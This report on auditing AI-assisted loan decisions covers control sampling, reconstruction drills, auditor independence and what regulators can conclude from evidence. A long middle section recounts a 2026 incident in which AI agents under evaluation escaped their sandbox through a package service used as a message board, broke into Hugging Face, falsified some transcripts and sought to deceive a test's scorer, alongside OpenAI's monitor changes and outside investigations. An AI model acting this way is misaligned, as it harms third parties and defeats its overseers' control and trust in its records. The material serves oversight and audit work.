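The PCAOB ranks four ways of testing a control by how much evidence they ordinarily produce. Asking staff produces the least and is never enough by itself. Observation, inspection of documents and re-performance produce progressively more. At the lender, observation is weak because an officer will probably open every payslip while an auditor is watching. For re-performance, an auditor uses the documents to work out what the applicant can afford, without seeing the officer's figure, and then compares the two figures.

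In this example, 59 of the 60 random files pass. In the other, the officer estimated that the applicant could afford €310 a month, and had entered the same figure for the two previous applicants, whose incomes were quite different. Nine of the 40 fast decisions contain similar repeated figures.

That pattern is easy for software to find, so the auditors search all 10,000 decisions for runs of three or more identical estimates. They find 130 runs, 112 of them from one officer. The random sample could show only that the failure rate was probably below 7.7%, whereas the search identifies the affected cases. However, the search finds only this kind of failure, and the 7.7% bound still applies to failures nobody has thought to search for.

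The OCC's handbook tells examiners to look for the root cause of exceptions and whether several have the same cause. The auditors interview the officer and learn that he had covered for two absent colleagues and decided about 90 applications a day for two weeks. A reprimand would leave the cause in place, because the next officer to cover for two colleagues would have no more time for each application.

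### The reconstruction drill

The auditors also test whether the lender can explain a single decision at short notice. *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, an article by the technologist Kostakis Bouzoukas in The Regulatory Review (31 March 2026), proposes a regular exercise in which a team from several departments rebuilds one recent case from timestamped records within a set time. Someone independent must be able to follow the resulting file from beginning to end. Bouzoukas borrows the idea from cybersecurity, where organisations run exercises because a written plan does not show whether people can carry it out.

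The lender's auditors choose a refusal of 19 September at random, so that the AI team cannot offer a tidy case. They allow 72 hours, which Bouzoukas suggests as a starting point for some workflows, to be adjusted to the risk. An officer's memory may help the team find a record but may not replace one. The file has four parts:

| Part of the file | What the team finds | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| What happened: input, output, action and human edits, with times | All entries, linked by the application number | 40 minutes |
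| System in force: version, instructions, settings and approvals | The model version and a refusal threshold of 14%; no approval for lowering it from 15% | 5 hours, then abandoned |
| Chain of reliance: the main inputs and their sources | The income figure at once; the payslip only when the one person with access to the encrypted store returned | 2 days |
| Accountability and learning: owner, checks, monitoring and later changes | The officer, the manager and September's monitoring report; no later changes | 3 hours |

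The model had predicted a 14.6% chance of default, which would have led it to recommend approval under the old threshold. It recommended refusal because the threshold had changed, and the record of that change is missing. The team found an email in which a developer mentioned the new threshold, but nobody could show who had authorised it.

Bouzoukas treats an incomplete file as a sign of a weak control, not as proof of wrongdoing. Someone must take responsibility for repairing the control before the test is repeated. He also limits the exercise to cases where the model's output changed a consequential step, such as the priority of a complaint, so that it does not demand endless paperwork.

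The article is a proposal and reports no trial, so it is unknown whether organisations that pass these drills handle real inquiries better. The drills also cover very few cases. By the formula above, the upper bound on the share of decisions that the lender could not reconstruct is 95% after one successful drill and still 22% after 12 successful monthly drills. Drills are useful mainly for exposing gaps, so the lender should include some harder cases than the recent ones Bouzoukas has in mind, such as a decision near the end of its retention period or one made with a retired model.

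### Why a rerun may give a different answer

The lender reran its March applications with corrected incomes, using a scoring model that always gives the same output for the same inputs. If such a model gives a different score when rerun on the recorded inputs, something in the record is wrong or missing, and the auditors should treat the mismatch as a finding.

A language model may give a different answer when auditors rerun a case, even if the record is perfect. It usually chooses each word partly at random from the likely candidates. Switching off the random choice helps but may not be enough, because computers round numbers as they calculate, and the result can depend on the order of the operations. In ordinary computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 is very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A busy server may group its calculations differently from one minute to the next. If two candidate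 words are almost equally likely, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and every later word may then change.

The vendor may also have withdrawn the version of the model used in September, the credit bureau will return debts as they stand today, and a search of the lender's credit policy may find a newer edition. The lender already records the inputs, tool replies, versions and settings. Because of these changes, it should also keep the output exactly as the officer saw it, the text of any documents the model retrieved, and the random seed (the number that starts the sequence of random choices) if the vendor provides one.

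With these records, an investigator can establish what the model recommended without running it again. Rerunning the model can show how consistent its recommendation is. If the lender submits the saved input 20 times and the model recommends refusal 11 times, refusal was about as likely as not, which the officer probably did not know. Those 20 answers are new outputs, and none of them should replace the original in the file.

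### Grading, repairing and retesting

Under the PCAOB's standard, the severity of a deficiency depends on whether there is a reasonable possibility that the controls will fail and on how large the resulting error could be, not on whether an error has already happened. The payslip gap is therefore serious even if it harmed nobody in September. Several minor deficiencies that affect the same thing may also be serious when combined.

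| Finding | Type | Grade | Repair and person responsible | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Officers can ignore an alert about a payslip and still comply with R-2 | Design | High | Software requires the officer to open the payslip; head of lending | Try to decide a dummy case without opening it, then read a new random sample |
| 130 repeated estimates | Operation | High | Other officers review the 130 cases, and the lender limits daily caseloads; head of lending | Repeat the search on a full later month |
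| No approval for the new threshold | Operation | Medium | Software rejects a change without a recorded approval; head of model development | Attempt an unapproved change, then run another drill |

The standard also allows a control to be effective without operating perfectly. The auditors might reasonably conclude that a review control with a 1% failure rate works well enough for the lender's own purposes. But if the lender had told its regulator that officers make their own estimate for every application, the same files would contradict that claim. The audit report should state both conclusions.

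A retest needs new cases from a period when the repaired control has run long enough to show how it works. Rereading September's corrected files would show only that somebody had corrected them. The auditors can concentrate on where they found problems, as examiners do in an OCC example where earlier weaknesses were confined to two of a bank's four regions. The PCAOB also wants auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that staff cannot predict them.

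### Who the auditors report to

Many organisations describe their audit arrangements with the three lines model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA). At the lender, the loan officers and the AI team are the first line because they make the decisions and manage the resulting risks. The risk and compliance departments are the second line, which sets limits and challenges the first. Internal audit is the third line and examines both. It should report to the board, usually through an audit committee, because a head of lending who controlled the auditors' budget could cut short an unwelcome audit.

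*The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) reports that the IIA revised its statement on the model in July 2026 but kept the core structure. IIA Belgium's *Statement of Position* says that safeguards must be in place when the head of internal audit also takes on second-line duties. This is a risk with AI because a company with few specialists may ask its auditors to help write the AI policy and later to audit compliance with it. A milder form of the problem would arise in retesting if the lender's auditors had designed the new payslip check, because they would be judging their own work. They should describe the deficiency and let the head of lending choose the repair.

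An audit team can also be formally independent but depend on the AI team for every fact. If the auditors cannot query the decision database, they have to ask the people they are auditing to extract the files, and may not notice if the extract is incomplete. Read-only access would partly solve this, but someone on the audit team must know how to use it. Pinsent Masons, a law firm that advises lenders on AI contracts, suggests training staff, hiring specialists or engaging an independent expert. It adds that a supplier may refuse access to a model's code, in which case the lender will probably need enough information to see how inputs relate to outputs. The lender has to secure access to that information, and the right to bring in outside auditors, before it signs the contract.

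### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on how auditors' incentives affect their reports comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, industrial plants there with high pollution potential had been required to hire and pay a private auditor, who measured their emissions and reported to the state regulator. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, less than a proper set of measurements would usually cost.

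The researchers took 473 plants in two regions and randomly assigned about half to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund instead of payment from the plant.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the auditors' readings, chosen at random and without warning. The researchers call these repeat visits backchecks.
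- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closer to the backchecks earned more.

Under the old system, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the legal limit. For airborne particles, they reported only 7% of readings above the limit, compared with 59% in backchecks, and 73% just below it, compared with 19% in backchecks. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come simply from choosing more honest firms. The plants, mainly the dirtiest ones, which faced the heaviest penalties, also cut their pollution.

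The experiment tested all four changes together, so it cannot show how much of the effect came from no longer letting plants choose their auditors. Reported pollution rose sharply when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had a separate effect, but the researchers did not randomise its timing. Some false reporting continued. Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other sectors, and that the engineers doing the backchecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

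The results apply only partly to internal auditors. A lender's auditors do not compete for its business by offering lenient reports, so the 80% figure does not show how much they would improve. But the lender still chooses them, pays them and decides whether to promote them, and it cannot reproduce random assignment by an outsider. A second reader may also honestly disagree about whether an officer's estimate was reasonable, whereas two engineers who sample the same chimney can expect similar readings.

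Backchecks are the easiest part to copy. An outside reviewer could reread a random fifth of the files that the lender's auditors had passed, without telling them which, and report to the audit committee. The committee could base part of the auditors' pay on accuracy, but should not reward them for the number of faults they find, since that would replace one bias with another. A regulator can also check auditors' work. In another of the OCC's examples, examiners find new loans that broke a bank's lending policy without the required approval. The bank's internal audit had not raised the problem, so the examiners also establish why the auditors missed it.

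## What the records showed after real failures

People who investigate a failure have to use whatever records the organisation kept, whereas auditors planning a review can decide in advance which records they need. Five questions apply to every failure: what the organisation recorded, who read it and when, who could have stopped the system, what information reached the authorities, and what nobody could establish afterwards.

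In the best-documented recent case, in July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were part of an internal evaluation, not a customer deployment. To measure how well the models could hack, OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards that its public products have. The case is still useful to auditors of deployed systems because it involved alerts, logs and a decision about whether to stop.

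### What OpenAI's staff saw before the intrusion

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, some of which may have no solution. OpenAI meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other. According to the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, agents got around both restrictions by misusing an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They had been leaving each other notes there since 12 May, when OpenAI was still training some of the models. Staff came across signs of this several times:

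| Date (2026) | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response did not know the board existed |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool reported unusual scanning of the internal network; responders traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the service as a message board | On-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run |
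| 5 July | After the service crashed, responders found that someone had taken administrator control of it | They took it offline, kept its storage, revoked the agents' credentials and built a replacement; evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | An alert reported unusual use of the service's credentials | Responders began an investigation and soon started stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI | They contacted Hugging Face and connected the two incidents |

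The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the agents first extracted secrets from Hugging Face's servers. It worked as intended, and people read it the same day and identified its source. Under the Dagstuhl framework for human oversight, the information was available and someone detected it, but nobody interpreted it correctly. In its account of that day, OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to let the run continue.

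Stopping that run might not have prevented the intrusion, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face belonged to evaluations that began after the service was back. The decision to resume on 7 July was probably more important. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the company had not yet understood what the message board and the internet access meant for containment. The responders of 27 June had already identified the board, and OpenAI had that finding on record, but eight days later the board's existence was "not apparent" to the leaders of the next response, who needed the finding for their decision.

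The repair also failed. The replacement service came online early on 6 July, and agents reached the internet through it about 47 hours later. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that OpenAI did not detect this second breakout and shut the agents down only after they had hacked the other company.

Even then, stopping took several steps. OpenAI began halting ExploitGym runs soon after the alert of 19 July and blocked the evaluation on 20 July. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down all work with the family of models mainly responsible. An auditor would have been wrong to accept that report as proof of a complete stop, because staff found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

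### OpenAI's claim about its new monitoring

OpenAI has since expanded the software that checks its models' written reasoning for signs of misconduct. The company believes the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is weak evidence of how the monitor will perform on unfamiliar incidents in future. According to OpenAI's August summary, the company used hindsight from the investigation when reviewing old runs to make the monitor better at spotting the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident.

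An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it. OpenAI has addressed this more directly by changing its response rules. It now expects the people on call to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. In June, a run continued unless someone saw a reason to stop it. An internal auditor could test the new rule against the times of past alerts and pauses.

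### How Hugging Face's records exposed the link

OpenAI relied on more than its own records to discover the intrusion. Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's alert came on 19 July and contained nothing that linked the activity to Hugging Face.

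OpenAI and Hugging Face found the connection by comparing records. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials that OpenAI's responders found on 20 July. Its investigators had also found the network name of OpenAI's package service and the same outside storage account. The companies had kept their records independently, so the match was strong evidence that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI (2026) publicly acknowledged its role on 21 July, ten days after the first breach.

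Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions between 9 and 13 July, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Hugging Face's published analysis is in some respects more useful as evidence than OpenAI's. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that it includes code and evidence from the company's systems, while OpenAI's report is almost entirely prose with a table of events. OpenAI also left out the exact prompt it gave the agents. Readers of OpenAI's report therefore have to trust its summary on many points that they could check if they had the underlying records.

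On 9 September Fortune (2026) reported that outside researchers had found more of the agents' activity in other organisations' logs, without needing OpenAI's cooperation. They found close to 30 edits to a chemistry teacher's wiki between May and July. Vanderbilt University's public web statistics showed tens of thousands of requests for a single news page, and also exposed a user's access key that the agents had included in their queries.

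### The terms of the outside investigation

OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood studies how to keep AI systems under control. Their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, came out on the same day as OpenAI's. The two documents had different scopes, so they confirm each other on fewer points than a reader might expect:

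| | OpenAI's technical report | METR and Redwood's investigation |
|---|---|---|
| Period | April to late July | 26 June to 13 July, with almost all the data from 7 July onwards |
| Questions | Chosen by OpenAI | Seven agreed with OpenAI, on the models, their instructions, actions, reasoning, concealment and collaboration, and the role of ExploitGym |
| Access | OpenAI's own systems and staff | Six days on site; about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board, both supplied by OpenAI; interviews with nine researchers |
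| Control of the text | OpenAI | OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms |
| Decision not to stop on 27 June | Reported without a reason | Outside the agreed questions |

Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The June alert fell within the period they studied, but they did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident. The public therefore has only OpenAI's own account of the most important decision about human oversight.

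METR and Redwood took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of its model GPT-5.6 Sol, which they estimate would have cost about $400,000. They needed a model because three people could not read transcripts that were often millions of tokens long. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken a small part in the attack. They found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents whose transcripts it was reading. They checked what they could by hand but still had to rely on it substantially.

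### How complete the transcripts were

OpenAI originally planned for two days on site and supplied about 80 transcripts, then about 200 more, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. The investigators suspected that much was missing, and later learned that this set contained only about 30% of the relevant agent activity. OpenAI invited them back twice, and on the third visit provided a much larger set, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the message board.

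To test that set, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had written each one. They concluded that the transcripts now covered a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. The lender's auditors test completeness the same way when they match letters to decisions.

The records still had gaps. The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but not the time of each action, so the investigators had to reconstruct the order of events from other evidence. Many transcripts were missing small parts because the agents' working environments had been reset. Wijk and colleagues also found small, obvious falsifications by agents in about 7% of the transcripts, and could not rule out subtler ones.

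In a 6 October blog post, METR argues that organisations should treat the tools that observe AI systems as security-critical infrastructure. The falsified transcripts are good evidence for this.

The transcripts changed the explanation of the attack. According to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, OpenAI first said the agents thought Hugging Face might store the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues concluded from the agents' written reasoning that most of the attackers mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored so they could deceive the scorer. OpenAI likewise wrote in its August summary that most agents already had the answers. The reasoning is good evidence of what the agents were pursuing, but it can't establish how they came to behave this way. That would require training records, which the investigators did not examine.

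### Criticism of the terms

Fortune (2026) reported complaints that OpenAI had allowed only six days and had excluded both the agents' earlier escapes and their attack on OpenAI's own network. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former OpenAI employee, rejected the idea that trade secrets make wider access impossible. She argued that outside reviewers get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though those industries also care about their intellectual property. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had OpenAI's consent.

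The investigators are more favourable, calling the exercise "an excellent precedent" for third-party investigation. They consider it very valuable to bring in outsiders early, and they thank OpenAI's staff for finding time during a busy period. They state that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where the text says so. One marked redaction concerns how the main model was trained and used. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the emphasis and tone in response.

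Both views can be right. OpenAI gave the investigators more when they asked, raising their coverage from 30% to over 90% of the activity. But the original terms would have produced a much poorer report, and the investigators had no power to insist on better ones. Their report is fairly strong evidence about the agents but almost none about OpenAI's oversight of them. It answers the questions about the agents in detail, but an audit of OpenAI's controls would also have had to examine why staff let the run continue and why the finding about the message board did not reach the July response.

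### What reached the authorities

OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities, according to KQED. Hugging Face also reported the attack to law enforcement. But California's law on advanced AI did not require OpenAI to report it. The law requires large developers to notify the state within 15 days of discovering a critical safety incident. According to KQED, this covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and the law excludes evaluations like this one.

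The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had reported a separate incident in which its agents took over a German wiki. Fortune (2026) gives the AI Act's reporting deadline as 15 days for serious incidents and two days for the most severe. The Commission would not disclose when the report arrived, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the deadline. To check, a regulator needs to know both when it received the report and when the company first knew of the incident, and only the company's records show when it first knew.

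Members of the US Congress asked for more direct evidence. A letter published by the Office of Rep. Greg Casar (2026) asked OpenAI to release the incident logs and answer detailed questions by 24 August. OpenAI's report appeared two days after that date and contained a narrative and a timeline instead of the logs. Representative Pat Ryan said he and Casar had also asked whether OpenAI knew of similar cases, and that the company had refused to answer.

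### The Medicare portal and Anthropic's disclosure

In another case, an OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI knew about it in August and reported it to the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days and perhaps nearly six weeks later. To judge that delay, an auditor would need records of when an employee first recognised what had happened and who then decided when to tell the government. The portal's access log would be the natural independent record of what the agent did there.

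Anthropic, another AI developer, disclosed similar failures on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first announcement. Anadolu Agency reported that three Anthropic models had breached three organisations during wrongly configured evaluations dating back to April. One model had published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. As with Hugging Face, the tests affected real organisations. The disclosure came at least three months after the earliest of these evaluations.

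METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious to deeper investigation, The Decoder reports. Without such logs, the incidents are difficult to count. When KQED examined the question in July, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. The others may have had none, or may not have found or announced them.

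### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

Two cases involving cars on public roads show what can happen to the records of products already in use. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over and, with nobody in the car to stop it, dragged her about 20 feet.

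The car's cameras had recorded the dragging, and Cruise's staff knew of it by the next morning. They met regulators that day and played the video but did not mention the dragging. In some meetings, a poor internet connection interrupted the playback. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen only the footage up to the first stop, but Cruise said it had shown the whole video. The department received the full footage on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

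The written reports are easier to judge than the meetings because they still exist. Cruise's first reports to the federal road safety regulator omitted the dragging. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, blamed poor leadership and errors of judgement but found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay the regulator $1.5 million. It later admitted in a settlement with US prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and paid a further $500,000. The recording was accurate and complete throughout, but Cruise did not give a full account of it to the people who relied on that account.

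### The crash data in Benavides v. Tesla

The second dispute was over whether a record existed. In April 2019, a Tesla Model S with its Autopilot driver assistance switched on ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, while its driver reached for a dropped phone. The car killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her companion, Dillon Angulo. The driver could have braked. Tesla argued that he alone was at fault because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

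Within minutes of the crash, the car sent a file of sensor and video data to Tesla's servers and deleted its own copy. Years later, the plaintiffs asked for the data, which Tesla said it could not find. The plaintiffs' experts then recovered traces of the upload from the car's computer, and Tesla found the file on its servers. The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the file. Tesla denied this and said it had handled the data clumsily, not dishonestly.

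In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami assigned Tesla a third of the blame and ordered it to pay about $243 million. The trial judge refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026. The verdict concerned the car's design and Tesla's warnings, so it does not establish whether anyone hid the file on purpose. For an auditor, the important evidence is the trace left on the car, which could not replace the missing file but showed that the file had existed and where it had gone.

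### Where the information stopped

Missing records explain little in the cases with enough detail to judge. At OpenAI, information from the staff who saw the message board did not reach the leaders who decided to resume testing. At Cruise, information held by the company did not reach its regulators, and at Tesla, information on the company's servers did not reach the people suing it. In the Medicare case, the company's report came late, though the dates alone do not show why. An internal auditor who tests only whether a log is complete would miss all these failures. The auditor also needs to pick a serious alert and follow it from the first person who read it to the last person who needed to know.

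The cases differ in how far an outsider could check the company's account. Hugging Face had its own evidence, and the experts in the Tesla case had a physical computer to examine. Cruise's regulators could compare what they had heard with the full video once they obtained it. No comparable outside record of the 27 June decision at OpenAI is public, so the evidence is limited to what the company wrote down at the time and chooses to release.

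## What a regulator can conclude from the evidence

In November 2028 the lender's regulator asks for proof that loan officers correct the AI system's mistakes. The lender sends its review policy R-2, a certificate for its AI management system, September's logs, the internal auditors' report on their sample, and the results of the seeded-error test. All of this may be genuine, but how far it helps depends on which of four claims the regulator wants to settle:

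1. **A procedure exists.** R-2 requires an officer to make their own estimate before any decision letter goes out.
2. **Staff followed it.** Officers made those estimates in September.
3. **It catches the failures it is meant to catch.** When a recommendation is wrong, officers usually notice and change the outcome.
4. **The system is acceptably safe in use.** With the model and the officers working together, wrongful refusals, unaffordable loans and discrimination are rare enough for the lender to continue.

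Evidence for one claim may not support the next. The officer who refused the loan on 14 March followed R-2 and still missed the misread payslip. Officers might also catch 90% of wrong recommendations without making the system safe. If the model makes 100 wrong recommendations a month, they miss ten, but if it makes 3,000, they miss 300. A later claim can also be true when an earlier one is false. A very accurate model could be safe in a month when officers ignored R-2, but the lender could not credit its review procedure for the good results.

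The fourth claim also needs a standard of acceptability, which no record contains. A study might find that 2% of refusals are wrongful, but someone with authority has to decide whether 2% is tolerable. The lender can write each of the first three as an auditable claim, but the fourth is closer to what engineers call a safety case, an evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Zhao draws a similar distinction, in which the developer argues in a safety case that the system is safe, whereas a third party checks an auditable claim against records.

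### What each kind of evidence supports

| Evidence | Strongest claim it can support | What would defeat the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | 1 | The policy was not in force at the time, or the software lets staff bypass it |
| Management-system certificate | 1, and partly 2 for the processes that the certifier examined | The certificate does not cover the lending system, or the lender has changed the process since |
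| Log | 2 | Events are missing, or entries were false when written |
| Random sample of files | 2, with an upper bound on the failure rate | The list of files was incomplete, or the auditors overlooked faults |
| Seeded-error test | 3, for the kinds of error seeded | Real errors are harder to spot, or officers recognised the test cases |
| Incident data | Strong evidence against 3 or 4, weak evidence for them | Incidents happened but nobody noticed or reported them |
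| Outcome study | 4, for the outcomes it measures | Important outcomes are missing, or something else explains the result |

Incident data are easy to misread because a low count is reassuring. Suppose the lender wrongly refuses 200 people a month. One in ten suspects a mistake, and half of those complain, so the lender receives ten complaints. If its telephone line starts sending three-quarters of callers to the wrong department, the lender will record only two or three. A chart of complaints would show a large improvement, although the number of wrongful refusals would be the same. A single well-documented complaint can still disprove a claim that the procedure catches every misread payslip.

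An outcome study needs a comparison group from the same period. If 6% of borrowers defaulted before the lender introduced the AI system and 5% did so afterwards, the system may have helped, but unemployment may also have fallen or the lender may have become stricter. The lender could separate these explanations by randomly assigning some applications to officers who decide without the system's recommendation. It would also have to choose which outcomes to report before the study starts, because otherwise it could report the default rate and leave out how many applicants it refused.

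The table omits accuracy scores from before release because they concern only the model. These scores can mislead even about how well the model predicts. Zhao quotes a warning from a draft by NIST, the US standards institute, that benchmarks "often measure proxies contained in datasets". A lender's usual test data have this weakness because they consist of past loans and leave out everyone it refused.

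The regulator also has to check that different pieces of evidence describe the same system. The lender ran its seeded-error test in March, when the model recommended refusal above a 15% predicted chance of default. The auditors' sample comes from September, after someone had lowered the threshold to 14%. The regulator therefore cannot conclude from the test how well officers caught errors in September, or from the sample whether they followed the policy in March.

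### The refusals whose outcome nobody sees

The lender finds out that it approved a bad loan when the borrower stops paying, but it never finds out that it refused someone who would have repaid. Statisticians call this a selective labels problem because the decision determines which outcomes anyone can observe.

Suppose in a typical month the lender approves 7,000 applications and refuses 3,000. Two years later, 350 of the 7,000 borrowers have defaulted, a rate of 5%. The lender has no repayment data for the 3,000 people it refused, so it can't tell from its records how many of them would have defaulted if approved.

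A regulator should specify what it means by "wrongful refusal" before it asks for a rate, because the term has two senses. A refusal can be wrongful because the lender would have approved the loan under its own rules with the correct facts, as when software misreads an income. Auditors can find some of these refusals by comparing files with payslips, but they will miss any case where the file lacks the relevant fact. A refusal can also be wrongful because the applicant would have repaid. Such refusals can be common even when nobody makes a mistake. If the model correctly gives 100 applicants a 19% chance of default and the lender's threshold excludes them all, about 81 of those refused would have repaid.

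A lender can appear to improve by refusing more people, because its records show which borrowers defaulted but not which refused applicants would have repaid. Suppose it lowers the threshold from 15% to 14%, which turns another 200 of the month's approvals into refusals. About 29 of those applicants would have defaulted. The lender now has 321 defaults among 6,800 loans, so the default rate falls from 5.0% to 4.7%. The other 171 would have repaid, but no measure of the system's errors counts them.

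A lender can obtain partial evidence in three ways, each with its own weakness.

A lender can test its model's predictions by approving some borderline applicants at random. Suppose it lends to 100 people whose predicted chance of default averaged 17%, and 12 of them default. The 95% interval for the default rate is about 7–20%, so the model may well have been right. With 400 loans and 48 defaults, the interval would narrow to about 9–16%, which would suggest that the model overstates the risk for this group. But the lender would have to wait two years for the result, and may have replaced the model by then. It would also have lent money to people who could not repay it, and consumer credit law may limit such lending. The lender still could not check the model's predictions for applicants with a predicted risk of 40%.

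A regulator can compare strict loan officers with lenient ones without any extra lending. Suppose two officers each receive 1,000 applications at random. The strict one approves 650, of which 26 end in default, and the lenient one approves 750, of which 40 do. If the lenient officer would approve everyone the strict one would, the extra 100 loans account for 14 defaults, so about 86% of the people whom only the strict officer would have refused would have repaid. This estimate is valid only if the lender assigns applications at random and the officers differ in strictness, not in which applicants they favour. It doesn't cover people whom both officers would refuse.

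The lender can also ask a credit bureau whether refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere repaid their loans. These people are probably not typical of refused applicants, because another lender accepted them. They may also have received a smaller loan or a different interest rate.

Missing outcomes also weaken a test for discrimination. Even if approved men and approved women default at the same rate, the lender may still have refused many creditworthy women. Comparing refusal rates does not settle the question, since male and female applicants may differ in income or debt. The regulator would need evidence about applicants near the threshold, or a test in which officers decide files that are identical except for the applicant's sex.

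With these limits in mind, the regulator might assess the lender's evidence as follows:

| Claim | Evidence | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A procedure exists | R-2 and the auditors' walkthrough | Supported, although the procedure has a gap: officers may ignore an alert about a payslip |
| 2. Staff followed it | Matched letters and logs, 60 sampled files, a search for repeated estimates | Contradicted for "every application"; the sample leaves a failure rate below about 7.7% possible |
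| 3. It catches wrong recommendations | 28 of 40 seeded errors caught | Supported only for errors like the seeded ones, under March's settings |
| 4. The system is acceptably safe | Default rate and complaints | Undecidable: nobody has measured repayment among refused applicants or set an acceptable error rate |

Being unable to settle the fourth claim from the evidence does not show that the system is dangerous. The regulator could let the lender keep using the system while the lender collects better evidence, or restrict the system until the lender has that evidence.

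### Self-assessment, standards and certificates

The AI Act does not require an outsider to examine a credit system before the lender uses it. Buscemi and colleagues describe two routes by which a provider can demonstrate conformity. Under Annex VI, the provider carries out the assessment itself, which the Act calls internal control. Under Annex VII, a notified body does so, meaning an independent assessor that a member state has designated. Article 43 assigns credit assessment to the first route. A lender that builds its own system therefore has to:

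- verify that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements;
- examine its technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements for high-risk systems;
- verify that its design process and its plan for monitoring the system in use match that documentation.

The lender then signs an EU declaration of conformity and applies the CE marking. The declaration is the lender's own statement that it made these checks and that the system passed. It supports the claim that procedures exist, and the file behind it may contain useful test results. But the lender makes the assessment before putting the system into service, so the declaration cannot show whether officers followed R-2 afterwards.

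Self-assessment also gives the lender some freedom in interpreting the rules. Buscemi and colleagues break the Act's requirements into checks that an assessor can carry out, but they don't consider their breakdown definitive and allow others to divide the requirements differently according to the sector and the risk. Two careful lenders could therefore use different checklists and both declare conformity, so a regulator needs the checklists as well as the declarations to compare them.

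Harmonised standards should eventually reduce this variation. Under Article 40, a system that follows a harmonised standard has a presumption of conformity once the EU has published the standard's reference in its Official Journal. The presumption applies only to the requirements that the standard covers, and an authority can rebut it. It puts the burden of argument on the authority but is not evidence about the system itself. If the lender's log follows a harmonised logging standard, the regulator must start by presuming that the log meets the corresponding part of Article 12, but can still find that half of September's refusals are missing from it.

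An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate means that an outside certification body has examined an organisation and attests that its AI management system meets this international standard. The management system consists of the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and corrections through which the organisation controls its use of AI. Buscemi and colleagues point out that the standard's requirements are about processes and that it does not specify how to verify the AI Act's own requirements. It is not a harmonised standard under the Act, so certification brings no presumption of conformity.

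The certificate still adds something to the lender's own declaration, because an outsider has looked at how the lender works. The regulator should first check the certificate's scope, since one that covers the lender's customer service chatbot is irrelevant to loan decisions. The regulator should also ask for the auditor's findings and the date of the last visit, because a certificate usually records only the final result. A certifier who examined the lending department would have checked whether the lender plans and reviews its tests, but would not have rerun the seeded-error test or measured wrongful refusals.

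### What authorities can demand

Under Article 21 of the AI Act, a regulator that makes a reasoned request can obtain more than certificates and declarations. The provider must hand over the information and documents needed to demonstrate conformity and give access to the system's automatic logs, as far as it controls them. Like the record-keeping duties, this article applies to credit systems from December 2027.

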